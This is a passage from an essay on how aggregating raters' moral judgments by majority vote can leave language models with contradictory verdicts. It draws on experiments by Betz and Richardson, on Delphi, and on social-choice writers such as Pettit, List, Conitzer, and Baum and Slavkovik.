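To see why, take the claims that A is taller than B and that B is taller than C. Authors with the ranking A, B, C accept both, authors with C, B, A accept neither, and everyone else accepts exactly one. The shares of authors who accept each claim therefore add up to more than 1 exactly when the ranking A, B, C has more supporters than its reverse. The same reasoning applies to the other two pairs of claims, and the two lowest shares add up to more than 1 only if every pair does.

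In a very large society whose authors rank the players at random, each condition holds about half the time, almost independently of the others, so the vote shares fail the test in about 12.5% of cases. Majorities accept all three claims in only about 4.4% of cases, and the vote shares are never incoherent. We should therefore expect a substantial rate of violations from a model that accurately reports a divided society's opinions.

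The figure of one in five is still useful as an upper limit. If three degrees of belief add up to more than 2, the two lowest must add up to more than 1, because the highest cannot exceed 1. The same is true if all three are above one half. The test therefore catches every sampled set where the model's beliefs are too high to be coherent, and every set where rounding them would make the model accept all three claims, but it also catches many others.

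Vote ratios can also produce false violations because they count a missing judgment as 0.5. Suppose every author says A is taller than B and B is taller than C, but A and C are too far apart for any of them to compare. The vote ratios are 1 for "A is taller than B", 1 for "B is taller than C" and 0.5 for "C is taller than A". They add up to 2.5, which is incoherent, so the test finds a violation even though the authors agree about everything. This cannot happen if authors can state everything they believe, since the coherence proof for vote shares extends to that case.

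The correlation of 0.54 combines both kinds of society, so some of it may come from silence rather than disagreement. Self-training also reduced violations more in models whose authors could compare only nearby players. Part of that improvement may have come from filling in conclusions the authors believed but never wrote down.

Overconfidence could turn coherent vote shares into incoherent beliefs. Betz and Richardson found that most models' degrees of belief were more extreme than the vote ratios. If a model raises three shares of 2/3 to 0.8 each, their sum rises from 2 to 2.4. However, models trained on many authors who strongly disagreed tended to be underconfident, and majority cycles seem most likely in such societies.

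The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models learn something close to vote shares when most authors express a view, but weaker evidence that aggregation makes the models' degrees of belief incoherent.

### A direct test of coherence

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, measured coherence more directly in 60 models, each trained on texts by 15 simulated authors. They asked whether the models followed several rules of probability, including these:

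- **Complement.** The degrees of belief in a claim and in its negation add up to 1. The models satisfied this rule.
- **Commutation.** When a model reads two claims before answering a question, their order does not affect the answer. The models often violated this rule.
- **Multiplication.** The probability of X times the probability of Y given X equals the probability of Y times the probability of X given Y. The models often violated this rule too.

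Unlike many of the transitivity violations, failures of commutation and multiplication show real incoherence, but aggregation does not explain them well. In a fixed group of authors with complete rankings, the share who accept both X and Y is the same regardless of which claim is counted first. A model that had learned the group's opinions perfectly, and could report what share of authors who accept one claim also accept the other, would satisfy both rules. Incomplete learning or sensitivity to sentence order seems a more likely cause.

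The 2023 paper also uses a different test of transitivity. If two claims together imply a third, the degree of belief in the third must be at least the product of the degrees of belief in the other two. Betz and Richardson acknowledge that this isn't a rule of probability. Three jointly impossible claims believed to degree 0.6 each pass this test, because the first two imply the negation of the third, and 0.4 is more than 0.6 × 0.6. The same claims fail at 2/3 each, because 1/3 is less than 4/9, although these numbers are coherent too. The vote shares in the original doctor example were also 2/3 each, so a model whose degrees of belief matched that panel's vote shares would fail. Some models violated this constraint more than 15% of the time.

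Self-training again reduced violations of transitivity, commutation and multiplication. Betz and Richardson then trained the models on a new claim that contradicted something all the authors agreed on. When self-training continued, the models learned the new claim without a significant loss of probabilistic coherence. When the models were trained on the new claim alone, both coherence and consistency became much worse. Correcting moral verdicts one at a time might disrupt connected verdicts in the same way, though rankings in an artificial language are limited evidence for that.

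DebateLab@KIT summarizes both papers on its website in *Can Large Language Models Rationally Revise Their Beliefs?* According to the summary, the experiments confirmed that large language models aggregate the views in their training texts, and discursive dilemmas can explain the resulting inconsistencies. Betz and Richardson are more cautious in the 2022 paper. They leave open how far aggregation explains contradictions in models trained on natural language, and say their study "merely *suggests* explanatory hypotheses".

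### Delphi's verdicts

Delphi, the 2021 model trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank, gave some verdicts that are hard to reconcile. Betz and Richardson report that it labeled all three of these actions wrong: hurting a cat so that a dog could survive, hurting the dog so that the cat could survive, and letting both die.

These verdicts contradict one another only if there is no fourth option and at least one option must be permissible. Some philosophers reject the second assumption because they think every option in a true moral dilemma is wrong. If both assumptions hold, majority voting could have produced the contradiction. For example, if three raters each think a different option is permissible and the other two are wrong, each option is judged wrong by two votes to one.

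A single rater could also have given all three answers. Someone who reads "hurting a cat" and "letting two animals die" on different days might condemn both without noticing that they were alternatives. The Norm Bank doesn't link such judgments or identify who made them, so Delphi's outputs cannot show which explanation is right.

A second example from the same paper suggests that models produce contradictions for other reasons too. XLM-RoBERTa, another language model, placed Warsaw north of Berlin, Berlin north of Paris, and Paris north of Warsaw. This has the form of a Condorcet cycle, but most people who write about Paris and Warsaw probably don't place Paris further north. A discursive dilemma cannot explain the cycle unless a majority holds each claim in it.

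Talat and colleagues argue that any model built for Delphi's task must be inconsistent. People disagree about morality, so a dataset drawn from a diverse group will contain conflicting judgments. A model can accommodate these if it only describes how opinion is divided. But Delphi gives a verdict on whatever situation a user describes, and a moral verdict is a claim about how people ought to act. A single ethical outlook cannot contain conflicting claims of this kind. Talat and colleagues therefore argue that praising the diversity of the training data amounts to saying that an ideal ethical model should contradict itself.

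A model trained on conflicting data can still be consistent. It could learn to reproduce one rater's views throughout, or a developer could train it on the closest consistent set of labels. The impossibility theorems don't rule this out, since they show only that some combinations of opinions produce inconsistent majority verdicts. Whether a particular model contradicts itself depends on what its raters believed and how it learned from them.

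The problem can arise when a system moves from describing moral views to prescribing them, a distinction Talat and colleagues make. They say that a well-fitted model can at best match the results of a poll of the population that supplied its labels. The contradiction becomes possible when a system instead gives only the most likely verdict on each question, as though it were the answer.

They also object to averaging moral judgments at all. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can come very close to the truth, but they deny that moral questions have a single verifiable answer. This objection applies even to a perfectly consistent model, which could still reproduce a majority's prejudices. Their example is discrimination against Roma people, which most of the population supports in some parts of Europe.

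### Consistency tests of language models

Researchers have tested the moral judgments of many models since Delphi. *Beyond Verdicts*, a 2026 survey by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviews 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. Their search ended in July 2025, so the survey does not cover models released after that.

In 52 of the papers, researchers compared the models' answers with a reference standard, such as the judgments of crowdworkers or experts. In 28, they checked whether models answered consistently across similar scenarios or when asked the same question again. Snoswell and colleagues describe the results across morally similar situations as discouraging and call for more attention to this kind of consistency.

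To detect a discursive dilemma, a tester has to ask about the grounds and the verdict in the same case, and establish that the model accepts the rule connecting them. Repeating a question or comparing answers across similar cases is not enough. A model that always says that the patient had a right to know, that the doctor had no stronger duty, and that the doctor did nothing wrong would score perfectly on repeated questions despite the contradiction. It could also give the same three answers about every similar doctor and score perfectly across similar cases.

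In 33 of the papers, researchers asked models to justify their verdicts, and these justifications may help testers find contradictions. If a model mentions the patient's right and says that nothing outweighed it, a tester could check whether its verdict follows. But none of the surveyed papers investigated whether the justifications were the real basis for the verdicts. A model might fit its reasons to a verdict it has already given, which would hide a contradiction that separate questions would reveal.

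Snoswell and colleagues cite List and Pettit to support their claim that a population's aggregated moral judgments have a "high probability" of being inconsistent or unreasonable. List and Pettit's theorem does not give this probability, which depends on how opinion is distributed.

### Tuning models to a collective score

A developer may want each model to be consistent and several models to agree with one another. *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that combines the judgments of several language models, rather than human raters, and adjusts models that differ too much from the combined judgment.

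GPT-4o mini wrote neutral summaries of 42,501 disputes from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole". Each model then scored how acceptable the conduct was, from 0 to 1, under five approaches to ethics: justice, virtue, deontology (which judges acts by duties and rules), utilitarianism (which judges acts by their effects on welfare) and common sense.

To combine the scores, Yuan and colleagues assume that conduct is either acceptable or unacceptable under each approach, and that each model tends to give acceptable conduct higher scores. They start by guessing each model's typical scores and use these to calculate the probability that each case is acceptable. They then use those probabilities to refine the typical scores, and repeat both steps until the estimates stabilize. Models that separate acceptable from unacceptable cases more clearly have more influence.

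Of four models, Llama2-13B agreed least with the collective verdicts on deontology and utilitarianism. Yuan and colleagues adjusted only the model's numerical representations of those two words and a small added layer that produced its score. They measured agreement with an F1 score, where 100 means a perfect match.

| Model and group | Approach | F1 before | F1 after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-13B, with three models from other families | Deontology | 37.7 | 59.0 |
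| Llama2-13B, with three models from other families | Utilitarianism | 41.6 | 49.8 |
| Llama2-13B, after a fifth model joined | Deontology | 38.8 | 44.9 |
| Llama2-13B, after a fifth model joined | Utilitarianism | 40.8 | 46.7 |
| Llama2-7B, with three other Llama models | Deontology | 39.8 | 37.9 |
| Llama2-7B, with three other Llama models | Utilitarianism | 43.1 | 39.1 |

Agreement fell in the group made up only of Llama models. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a weak consensus, since those models were uncertain and often disagreed. They consider it a strength that the method does not create agreement where there is none.

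These experiments did not test whether related verdicts were logically consistent. The F1 score compares a model with the group one verdict at a time, so a model could score 100 by reproducing every contradiction in the group's verdicts. Yuan and colleagues say they value "coherence over correctness", but by coherence they mean agreement with shared patterns of judgment. Their questions also allow little checking for consistency, because an act can be acceptable to a utilitarian and unacceptable to a deontologist without contradiction.

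Applied to connected questions, the method could make matters worse. Consider a simplified version in which three models answer yes or no to the questions about the doctor, with the same votes as the original raters. Suppose the method estimates that each model is right 80% of the time, and treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely before seeing any votes. With two votes for "yes" and one for "no", the probability that the patient had a right to know is

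0.8² × 0.2 / (0.8² × 0.2 + 0.2² × 0.8) = 0.8.

The same calculation gives 0.8 for "no stronger duty" and 0.2 for "the doctor did wrong". But if both premises have a probability of 0.8, the conclusion must have a probability of at least 0.6. The original vote shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 were coherent, but the method turned them into incoherent probabilities because it estimates a hidden answer to each question separately, without using the rule that connects the questions.

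### Separating aggregation from other causes

A contradiction in a model's moral verdicts can come from several sources, and they can all be present at once.

In 45 of the 69 papers that Snoswell and colleagues reviewed, researchers considered how a scenario's presentation affects a model's answer. If "Did she have a right to know?" and "Was he entitled to keep it from her?" lead a model to incompatible answers, the wording may be responsible. Ambiguity can have the same effect. Delphi judged "stabbing someone with a cheeseburger" more acceptable than "stabbing someone over a cheeseburger", but Talat and colleagues point out that the first phrase could describe either the weapon or the victim.

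Delphi labeled killing a bear wrong but killing a bear to save your child okay. These verdicts are compatible because the second description adds a reason. A short question leaves such context for the reader to fill in, so a rater may imagine one patient when judging the patient's rights and a different one when judging the doctor. Talat and colleagues also cite a study in which people resolved moral dilemmas differently in virtual reality than on paper.

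**Label noise.** Careless labelling could easily cause more contradictions than aggregation does. Suppose the correct labels in the doctor's case are consistent, but each label has an independent 10% chance of being wrong. The labels will be inconsistent 25% of the time if the correct answers to all three questions are "yes", and 11% of the time if they are all "no". Aggregating the judgments of three error-free raters, each equally likely to hold any consistent judgment set, produces a contradiction 9.4% of the time.

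Betz and Richardson avoided all three problems because their language was unambiguous and their authors never made mistakes. Researchers who study real moral labels would need another way to separate the causes.

The form of a contradiction is one clue to whether it came from aggregation or from errors. If all raters are consistent and answer every question, the only contradiction aggregation can produce in the doctor's case is "yes, yes, no". Errors can also produce a verdict that the doctor did wrong although the patient had no right to know. If errors are rare and the four consistent judgment sets are equally common, about three in eight of the contradictions caused by errors have the form "yes, yes, no".

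An experiment could provide stronger evidence. A researcher would start with cases that many people had answered in full and choose two panels of three raters for each case:

| | Panel 1 | Panel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First rater | yes, yes, yes | yes, yes, yes |
| Second rater | yes, no, no | yes, yes, yes |
| Third rater | no, yes, no | no, no, no |
| Majority | yes, yes, no | yes, yes, yes |

Both panels split two to one on every question and judge the same case, worded identically. They differ only in how the raters' answers fit together. The researcher would train one model on the majority labels from the first panels and an otherwise identical model on those from the second. The training data should also include many cases with other answers, so that neither model can succeed by giving the same three answers every time.

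If wording, missing context or random errors cause the contradictions, both models should give contradictory verdicts about equally often. If aggregation causes them, the first model should do so much more often, and its extra contradictions should have the form "yes, yes, no". The difference between the two rates would estimate how much aggregation contributes. Training a second pair of models on individual votes would show whether keeping the votes leads to coherent probabilities in practice, and whether rounding those probabilities to yes or no brings the contradictions back.

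Outside researchers usually cannot retrain a commercial model in this way, but they could ask it the connected questions in several wordings and ask a panel of people the same questions. If a contradiction disappears when the wording changes, aggregation is probably not the cause. If it persists, and mostly affects cases where the human majorities also conflict, aggregation becomes a more plausible explanation. This evidence would still be only suggestive, because the panel may not resemble the people whose writing and ratings shaped the model.

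## Whether inconsistent moral verdicts are a fault

Even if an experiment of this kind showed that majority voting had caused a model's contradictions, it would not settle whether the contradictions matter. Philosophers disagree about whether a group needs consistent views at all, and much depends on how people use the group's verdicts.

### Groups that have to keep their word

Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that a group with a purpose must sometimes overrule its own majorities. Such a group makes judgments over time about how to act, and a later majority vote may contradict them, as in the earlier example of the party that voted on taxes and defence.

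Suppose a hospital ethics committee votes in March that patients have a right to know their diagnoses, and in June that doctors have no stronger duty to withhold them. In September, a majority votes that a doctor who kept a diagnosis from his patient did nothing wrong. Doctors who follow the first two rulings will tell their patients, while doctors who follow the third may not. The committee's rulings no longer serve a single purpose, and nobody has much reason to respect the next one. Pettit thinks an inconsistent political party would become a "laughing-stock" for the same reason. He concludes that such groups must "collectivize reason", which means requiring consistency of the group's own judgments as well as each member's.

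A group can also restore consistency by changing an earlier verdict. Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Discursive Dilemma*, suggests that a group could vote on every question and revise either the conclusion or a premise only when its verdicts clash. The committee could clear the doctor and withdraw its June ruling. But people could not rely on a group that always revised its earlier judgments to fit its latest vote, so Pettit expects groups to keep many of those judgments and derive new ones from them.

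He also claims, more ambitiously, that a group that reasons in this way is an agent distinct from its members. He counts a group as an agent if it keeps its beliefs over time, gives them up when the evidence goes against them, draws conclusions from them and acts on them. A group can do all this while holding views that its members do not share. In the earlier example of the safety device, a group that votes on the premises approves a sacrifice that every employee rejects.

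A labelled dataset fails this test because it has no purpose, takes no action and does not revise its verdicts. The raters do not form an agent either if they are strangers who answer separately and never learn each other's answers. Pettit calls such a collection of people an "aggregate", and his argument for consistency does not apply to it.

A trained model is a harder case. A model that answers each question with no record of its earlier answers cannot stand by them or take them back. An AI system that carries out a long task keeps such a record, and its later steps depend on its earlier judgments, so it comes closer to passing. But Pettit's point about credibility applies even if no model is an agent, because the company that offers a model has purposes, and customers can hold the company to the model's verdicts. If a hospital buys a system to advise its staff, and one nurse gets the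 answer that patients have an overriding right to their diagnoses while another gets the answer that a doctor who withheld a diagnosis did no wrong, the hospital can fairly complain to the company.

Pettit allows that a group may occasionally tolerate an inconsistency, openly or in secret, but he doubts that it could do so habitually and remain effective. He also concedes that people often agree on a decision for different reasons, which leaves them with no shared premises to vote on. He replies that their past decisions will still bear on future ones. For moral labels, this reply works only if someone eventually uses the connected labels together.

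### Labels as reports of opinion

A defender of majority labels could reject the comparison with a committee. On the descriptive view, a label reports what most raters think, so "The patient had a right to know" means that most raters think she did. In the doctor's case, most raters do think so, most also think he had no stronger duty, and most think he did nothing wrong. These three statements do not contradict one another, because a different group of raters makes up each majority.

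The philosopher Anthony Quinton took a similar view of groups in general. In an example that Pettit quotes, saying that the working class is determined to resist anti-union laws means that all or most industrial workers are. Pettit objects that a group with beliefs only in this sense is not a thinker in addition to its members. Otherwise, we might as well count a separate thinker for every set of people in which most members agree about something. The defender of majority labels can accept this objection, since he never claimed that the raters made up a thinker.

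On the descriptive view, repairing the labels would be a mistake. If a poll finds majorities for lower taxes, for higher defence spending and against cuts elsewhere, a pollster who altered one answer to make the results consistent would be falsifying the data. A government may need to know that the public wants all three. Similarly, premise-based voting yields the label "the doctor did wrong", which misreports what most raters think.

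The contradiction returns when someone drops the words "most raters think" and uses the labels as verdicts, as Delphi did. How much it matters depends on the use. A program that consults only the verdict on the doctor never combines the three labels. A doctor deciding what to tell a patient can respect all three by telling her, because the verdict that silence is not wrong still allows him to speak. But a disciplinary panel must decide whether to punish a doctor who stayed silent, and explain why. It cannot respect all three labels, because the first two require it to find against him and the third requires it to clear him.

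A developer could have the model report the majority's opinion instead of giving a verdict, as in "Most of the people we asked thought the doctor did nothing wrong." That would be accurate and consistent with its other answers, but it wouldn't tell a panel whether to punish the doctor. The panel would have to work that out for itself.

### The lottery paradox

Another defence is that a single careful person can also end up with inconsistent beliefs. In a fair lottery with a million tickets, it seems reasonable to believe that any particular ticket will lose. But someone who believes this about every ticket contradicts his own knowledge that one of them will win. Any standard for belief short of complete certainty allows the same contradiction if the lottery is large enough. If he believes only what is more than 99% likely, 101 tickets are enough.

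The doctor's case works like a lottery with three tickets. A person might trust the three raters equally and give each one's judgment set a one-third chance of being right. "She had a right to know" rules out Rater 3's set, "he had no stronger duty" rules out Rater 2's, and "he did nothing wrong" rules out Rater 1's. Each claim is therefore two-thirds likely to be true, just as each ticket is two-thirds likely to lose. If this person accepts every claim that is more likely than not, they accept the same contradiction as the majority, even though their degrees of belief are coherent.

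Igor Douven and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed this parallel in *The Discursive Dilemma as a Lottery Paradox* (2007), using work on the lottery paradox to prove a variation on List and Pettit's theorem. Their version makes different assumptions about the agenda and the possible combinations of opinion, but it covers more voting rules, including those that violate independence and so let a group decide one question partly by the votes on others.

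A similar small argument applies to the doctor. Suppose the agenda also includes every combination of the original propositions, such as "at least one premise is true". The voting rule must treat all raters alike and accept whatever they all accept. It must also treat the four possible situations alike, so that swapping the supporters of two situations swaps their places in the group's verdict.

1. Each of the three raters believes in a different situation. Nobody believes in the fourth, where both premises are false.
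2. Suppose the group accepts some proposition that rules out Rater 1's situation. If Raters 1 and 2 exchanged opinions, the votes would look the same to a rule that ignores who cast them. The group must therefore also accept a matching proposition that rules out Rater 2's situation, and by the same reasoning one that rules out Rater 3's.
3. All the raters reject the fourth situation, so the group rules that out as well.
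4. No situation is left, and the group's verdicts are inconsistent.

A consistent group can therefore accept only what all three raters accept, for instance that at least one premise is true, and cannot say whether the doctor did wrong. This result does not depend on the group settling each question separately, so giving up independence is not enough to produce a verdict here. Something besides the votes has to favour one situation over another. Premise-based voting does this by giving p and q a special status, and sequential voting does it through the order of the questions.

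This conclusion depends on the raters being evenly split. If two of them had shared a judgment set, the group could have adopted it without favouring any situation in advance.

The lottery paradox may partly excuse the majority's contradiction. Henry Kyburg, who introduced the paradox in 1961, concluded that a rational person may accept each of several claims without accepting their conjunction. This view is attractive for large collections of moral labels. If each of 200 labels has an independent 99% chance of being correct, the chance that all are correct is only about 13%. It would be sensible to rely on each label while believing that at least one is wrong, even though these beliefs cannot all be true.

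But people can more easily ignore a contradiction spread over 201 beliefs than one between three answers about the same doctor. List (2006), in *When to defer to supermajority testimony*, measures how blatant an inconsistency is by how few propositions it takes to produce it. Believing a claim and its negation takes only two. List also imagines discovering that his smallest set of conflicting beliefs has 1,589 members, which hardly seems a serious failing.

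By this measure, majority voting can go wrong in a fairly blatant way. With consistent raters, it never accepts two incompatible propositions, but it can accept three that are jointly incompatible, as it does in the doctor's case. Raising the threshold makes any remaining contradictions less blatant. If the group requires more than five sixths of the votes, for example, any contradiction must involve at least seven propositions. List shows that this holds even if the raters are not fully consistent, as long as none of them contradicts themselves within six or fewer propositions. This is more realistic to expect of people answering a long questionnaire than full consistency.

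List calls the measure simple and crude, and it does not reflect what is at stake. The conflict over a patient's consent to an operation involved six propositions, yet it could matter far more than a conflict between three verdicts on a joke. The comparison with the lottery is also weak because a ticket holder knows the odds, whereas a two-thirds vote share becomes a degree of belief only with further assumptions. List notes that these assumptions concern how reliable people's reported beliefs are and how far they depend on one another.

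### Consistent procedures that disagree

Conitzer and colleagues treat inconsistency as a design problem. They accept that naive ways of combining people's views can lead to cycles and contradictions, but argue that social choice theory offers tools for preventing them. Developers who ignore the theory still face the problem, because a single reward model already combines many people's preferences. A company that instead gives its model a "constitution", a written list of principles to follow, must still decide who contributes to the list and how to merge their suggestions. Conitzer and colleagues warn that improvised methods could marginalise some groups and create conflict between groups. They expect a principled method to be fairer and more widely accepted.

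The difficulty is that there are many principled methods. Conitzer and colleagues illustrate this with 23 people who rank three options, A, B and C. Suppose the options are the three things the doctor could have done.

| Number of people | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Tell her today | Tell her family first | Say nothing |
| 4 | Tell her today | Say nothing | Tell her family first |
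| 9 | Tell her family first | Say nothing | Tell her today |
| 4 | Say nothing | Tell her today | Tell her family first |
| 2 | Say nothing | Tell her family first | Tell her today |

Three well-known methods recommend three different acts:

- **Borda count.** An option gets two points for each first place and one for each second place. Saying nothing wins with 25 points, against 24 for telling her family first and 20 for telling her today.
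- **Instant runoff.** Saying nothing has the fewest first places, so it drops out, and its six supporters' votes go to their second choices. Telling her today then beats telling her family first by 12 votes to 11.
- **Ranked pairs.** The majorities form a cycle. The method discards the narrowest of them, the 12 to 11 preference for telling her today over telling her family first. The remaining majorities put telling her family first at the top.

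Each method produces a consistent ranking, so consistency gives no reason to prefer one to another.

In *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, Baum and Slavkovik (2025) base a broader objection on choices of this sort, openly disagreeing with Conitzer and colleagues. Some developers hope to avoid disputes about moral theory by letting a system reflect what people collectively want. Baum and Slavkovik reply that this only relocates the moral questions, because somebody still has to decide whose views count, how to record and weigh them, and which procedure to use.

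All these decisions affect the verdict on the doctor. With the original three raters, the verdict is that he is to blame under premise-based voting but not under conclusion-based voting, and the raters' answers don't show which method to use. A developer who prefers conclusion-based voting because it results in fewer innocent people being blamed has made a moral judgment about blame.

Giving raters different weights can also remove the inconsistency. Suppose Rater 1 was once a patient whose own doctor hid a diagnosis from her, so the developer counts her vote three times. The claim that the doctor did wrong then has three votes out of five, each premise has four, and the majorities are consistent. Most theorists would object that this violates anonymity. But Baum and Slavkovik doubt that anonymity is always right in ethics, since people's background and experience shape what they can see.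 They also discuss the economist Amartya Sen's idea that some decisions belong to particular individuals. Perhaps only the patient should decide whether she wanted to hear her diagnosis, whatever the raters think. Sen proved that no procedure can always respect such authority while also meeting certain other attractive conditions.

Baum and Slavkovik divide a moral decision into stages, which helps show what each procedure leaves to the raters. A system first evaluates the considerations for and against each option, then assesses which options are permissible, and finally chooses one. Their main example is a program that must decide whether to censor the famous photograph of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. In one version, leaving the picture up has two considerations in its favour and one against, while censoring it has one on each side. The same evaluations lead to different results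 depending on the rule for assessing them. If an option needs two favourable considerations to be permissible, only leaving the picture up is permissible. If a single unfavourable consideration rules an option out, neither option is.

In the doctor's case, p and q belong to the evaluation and r to the assessment. In premise-based voting, the raters only evaluate, and the developer supplies the rule that turns their answers into a verdict. In conclusion-based voting, each rater does both steps. By choosing a voting method, the developer therefore also chooses who does the moral reasoning.

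Defenders of social choice can reply that moving a question from the verdict to the procedure may still be progress. People who will never agree about the doctor might agree on a procedure, as people who disagree about a defendant's guilt can accept the same rules for a trial. One procedure can cover thousands of cases, and people can examine it before they know whom it will favour. If the three raters instead chose a procedure after seeing the votes, and cared most about the verdict on the doctor, they would split as they had on the doctor, with Rater 1 supporting the premise-based procedure and the other two outvoting her.

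The two sides are closer than their open disagreement suggests. Conitzer and colleagues leave open who gives feedback and in what form, and they do not present any single method as the answer. Baum and Slavkovik would let developers keep using social aggregation, provided they state the moral assumptions behind it and leave those assumptions open to challenge. The two sides still disagree about whether formal properties can select a procedure. In the doctor's case, these properties rule out some procedures, but those that remain include some that condemn him and some that clear him.

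### Keeping the votes and giving no verdict

If every procedure involves a moral choice, a developer might prefer to publish only the vote shares. The shares of 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3 are coherent, keep the minority visible, and don't require anyone to decide whether premises outrank conclusions. Unlike a yes-or-no label, they also let users distinguish a question that splits the raters almost evenly from one on which almost everyone agrees.

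Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model might express such a division by giving different answers on different occasions, because any single answer to a controversial question leaves something out. They also mention voting rules that select a few answers to represent the range of opinion, which the model could then list together. In the doctor's case, it might list the answers that he did wrong, that he had a stronger duty to stay silent, and that she had no right to know. Each answer comes from a consistent judgment set, and the user can see that they are alternatives.

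Supermajority voting is a compromise, but List doubts that it is fully rational. A group may accept several claims without accepting what they jointly imply, as in the case of the patient's consent. Only unanimity prevents this in general, and people are seldom unanimous.

Giving no verdict is not neutral when someone has to act. If the hospital's disciplinary panel reaches no conclusion, the doctor keeps his job and the patient's complaint fails, just as if the panel had cleared him. Likewise, a doctor who waits for people to agree on whether he should tell his patient is withholding the information while he waits. According to Baum and Slavkovik, a system that finds no option permissible could choose the least objectionable one, ask a human or postpone the decision. The same responses are available when the votes give no clear answer, but asking a human lets one person decide, and postponing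 is possible only when the delay does no harm.

People can sometimes act on the spread of votes without first turning it into verdicts. Baum and Slavkovik describe a method for decisions under moral uncertainty that gives each moral view a weight, scores each option under each view, and chooses the option with the best weighted average. Suppose the hospital treats the one-third vote for "the doctor did wrong" as a one-third chance that he did. Disciplining him then has a two-thirds chance of being unjust, and letting him off has a one-third chance of being too lenient. The hospital should discipline him only if it thinks letting a guilty doctor off is more than twice as bad as punishing an innocent one.

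The same share of votes could support a different decision about the future. A rule requiring doctors to disclose diagnoses may do little harm where silence would have been acceptable, and prevent a serious wrong where it would not. If the hospital thinks needless disclosure is less than half as bad as wrongful silence, it should adopt the rule. It can therefore require disclosure from now on and still decline to punish the doctor who stayed silent. These decisions would seem to conflict as verdicts on whether silence is wrong, but they are consistent responses to the same one-third chance that it is, because how bad the two possible mistakes are, relative to each other, differs between the decisions.

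This approach still requires moral judgments about those costs, and the raters may disagree about them too. It also requires a reason to treat a share of votes as a probability, which is hard to give if moral questions have no correct answers. And it guides only what the hospital does. If the patient asks whether her doctor wronged her, the hospital can tell her how the raters voted, but it needs another procedure to answer yes or no.
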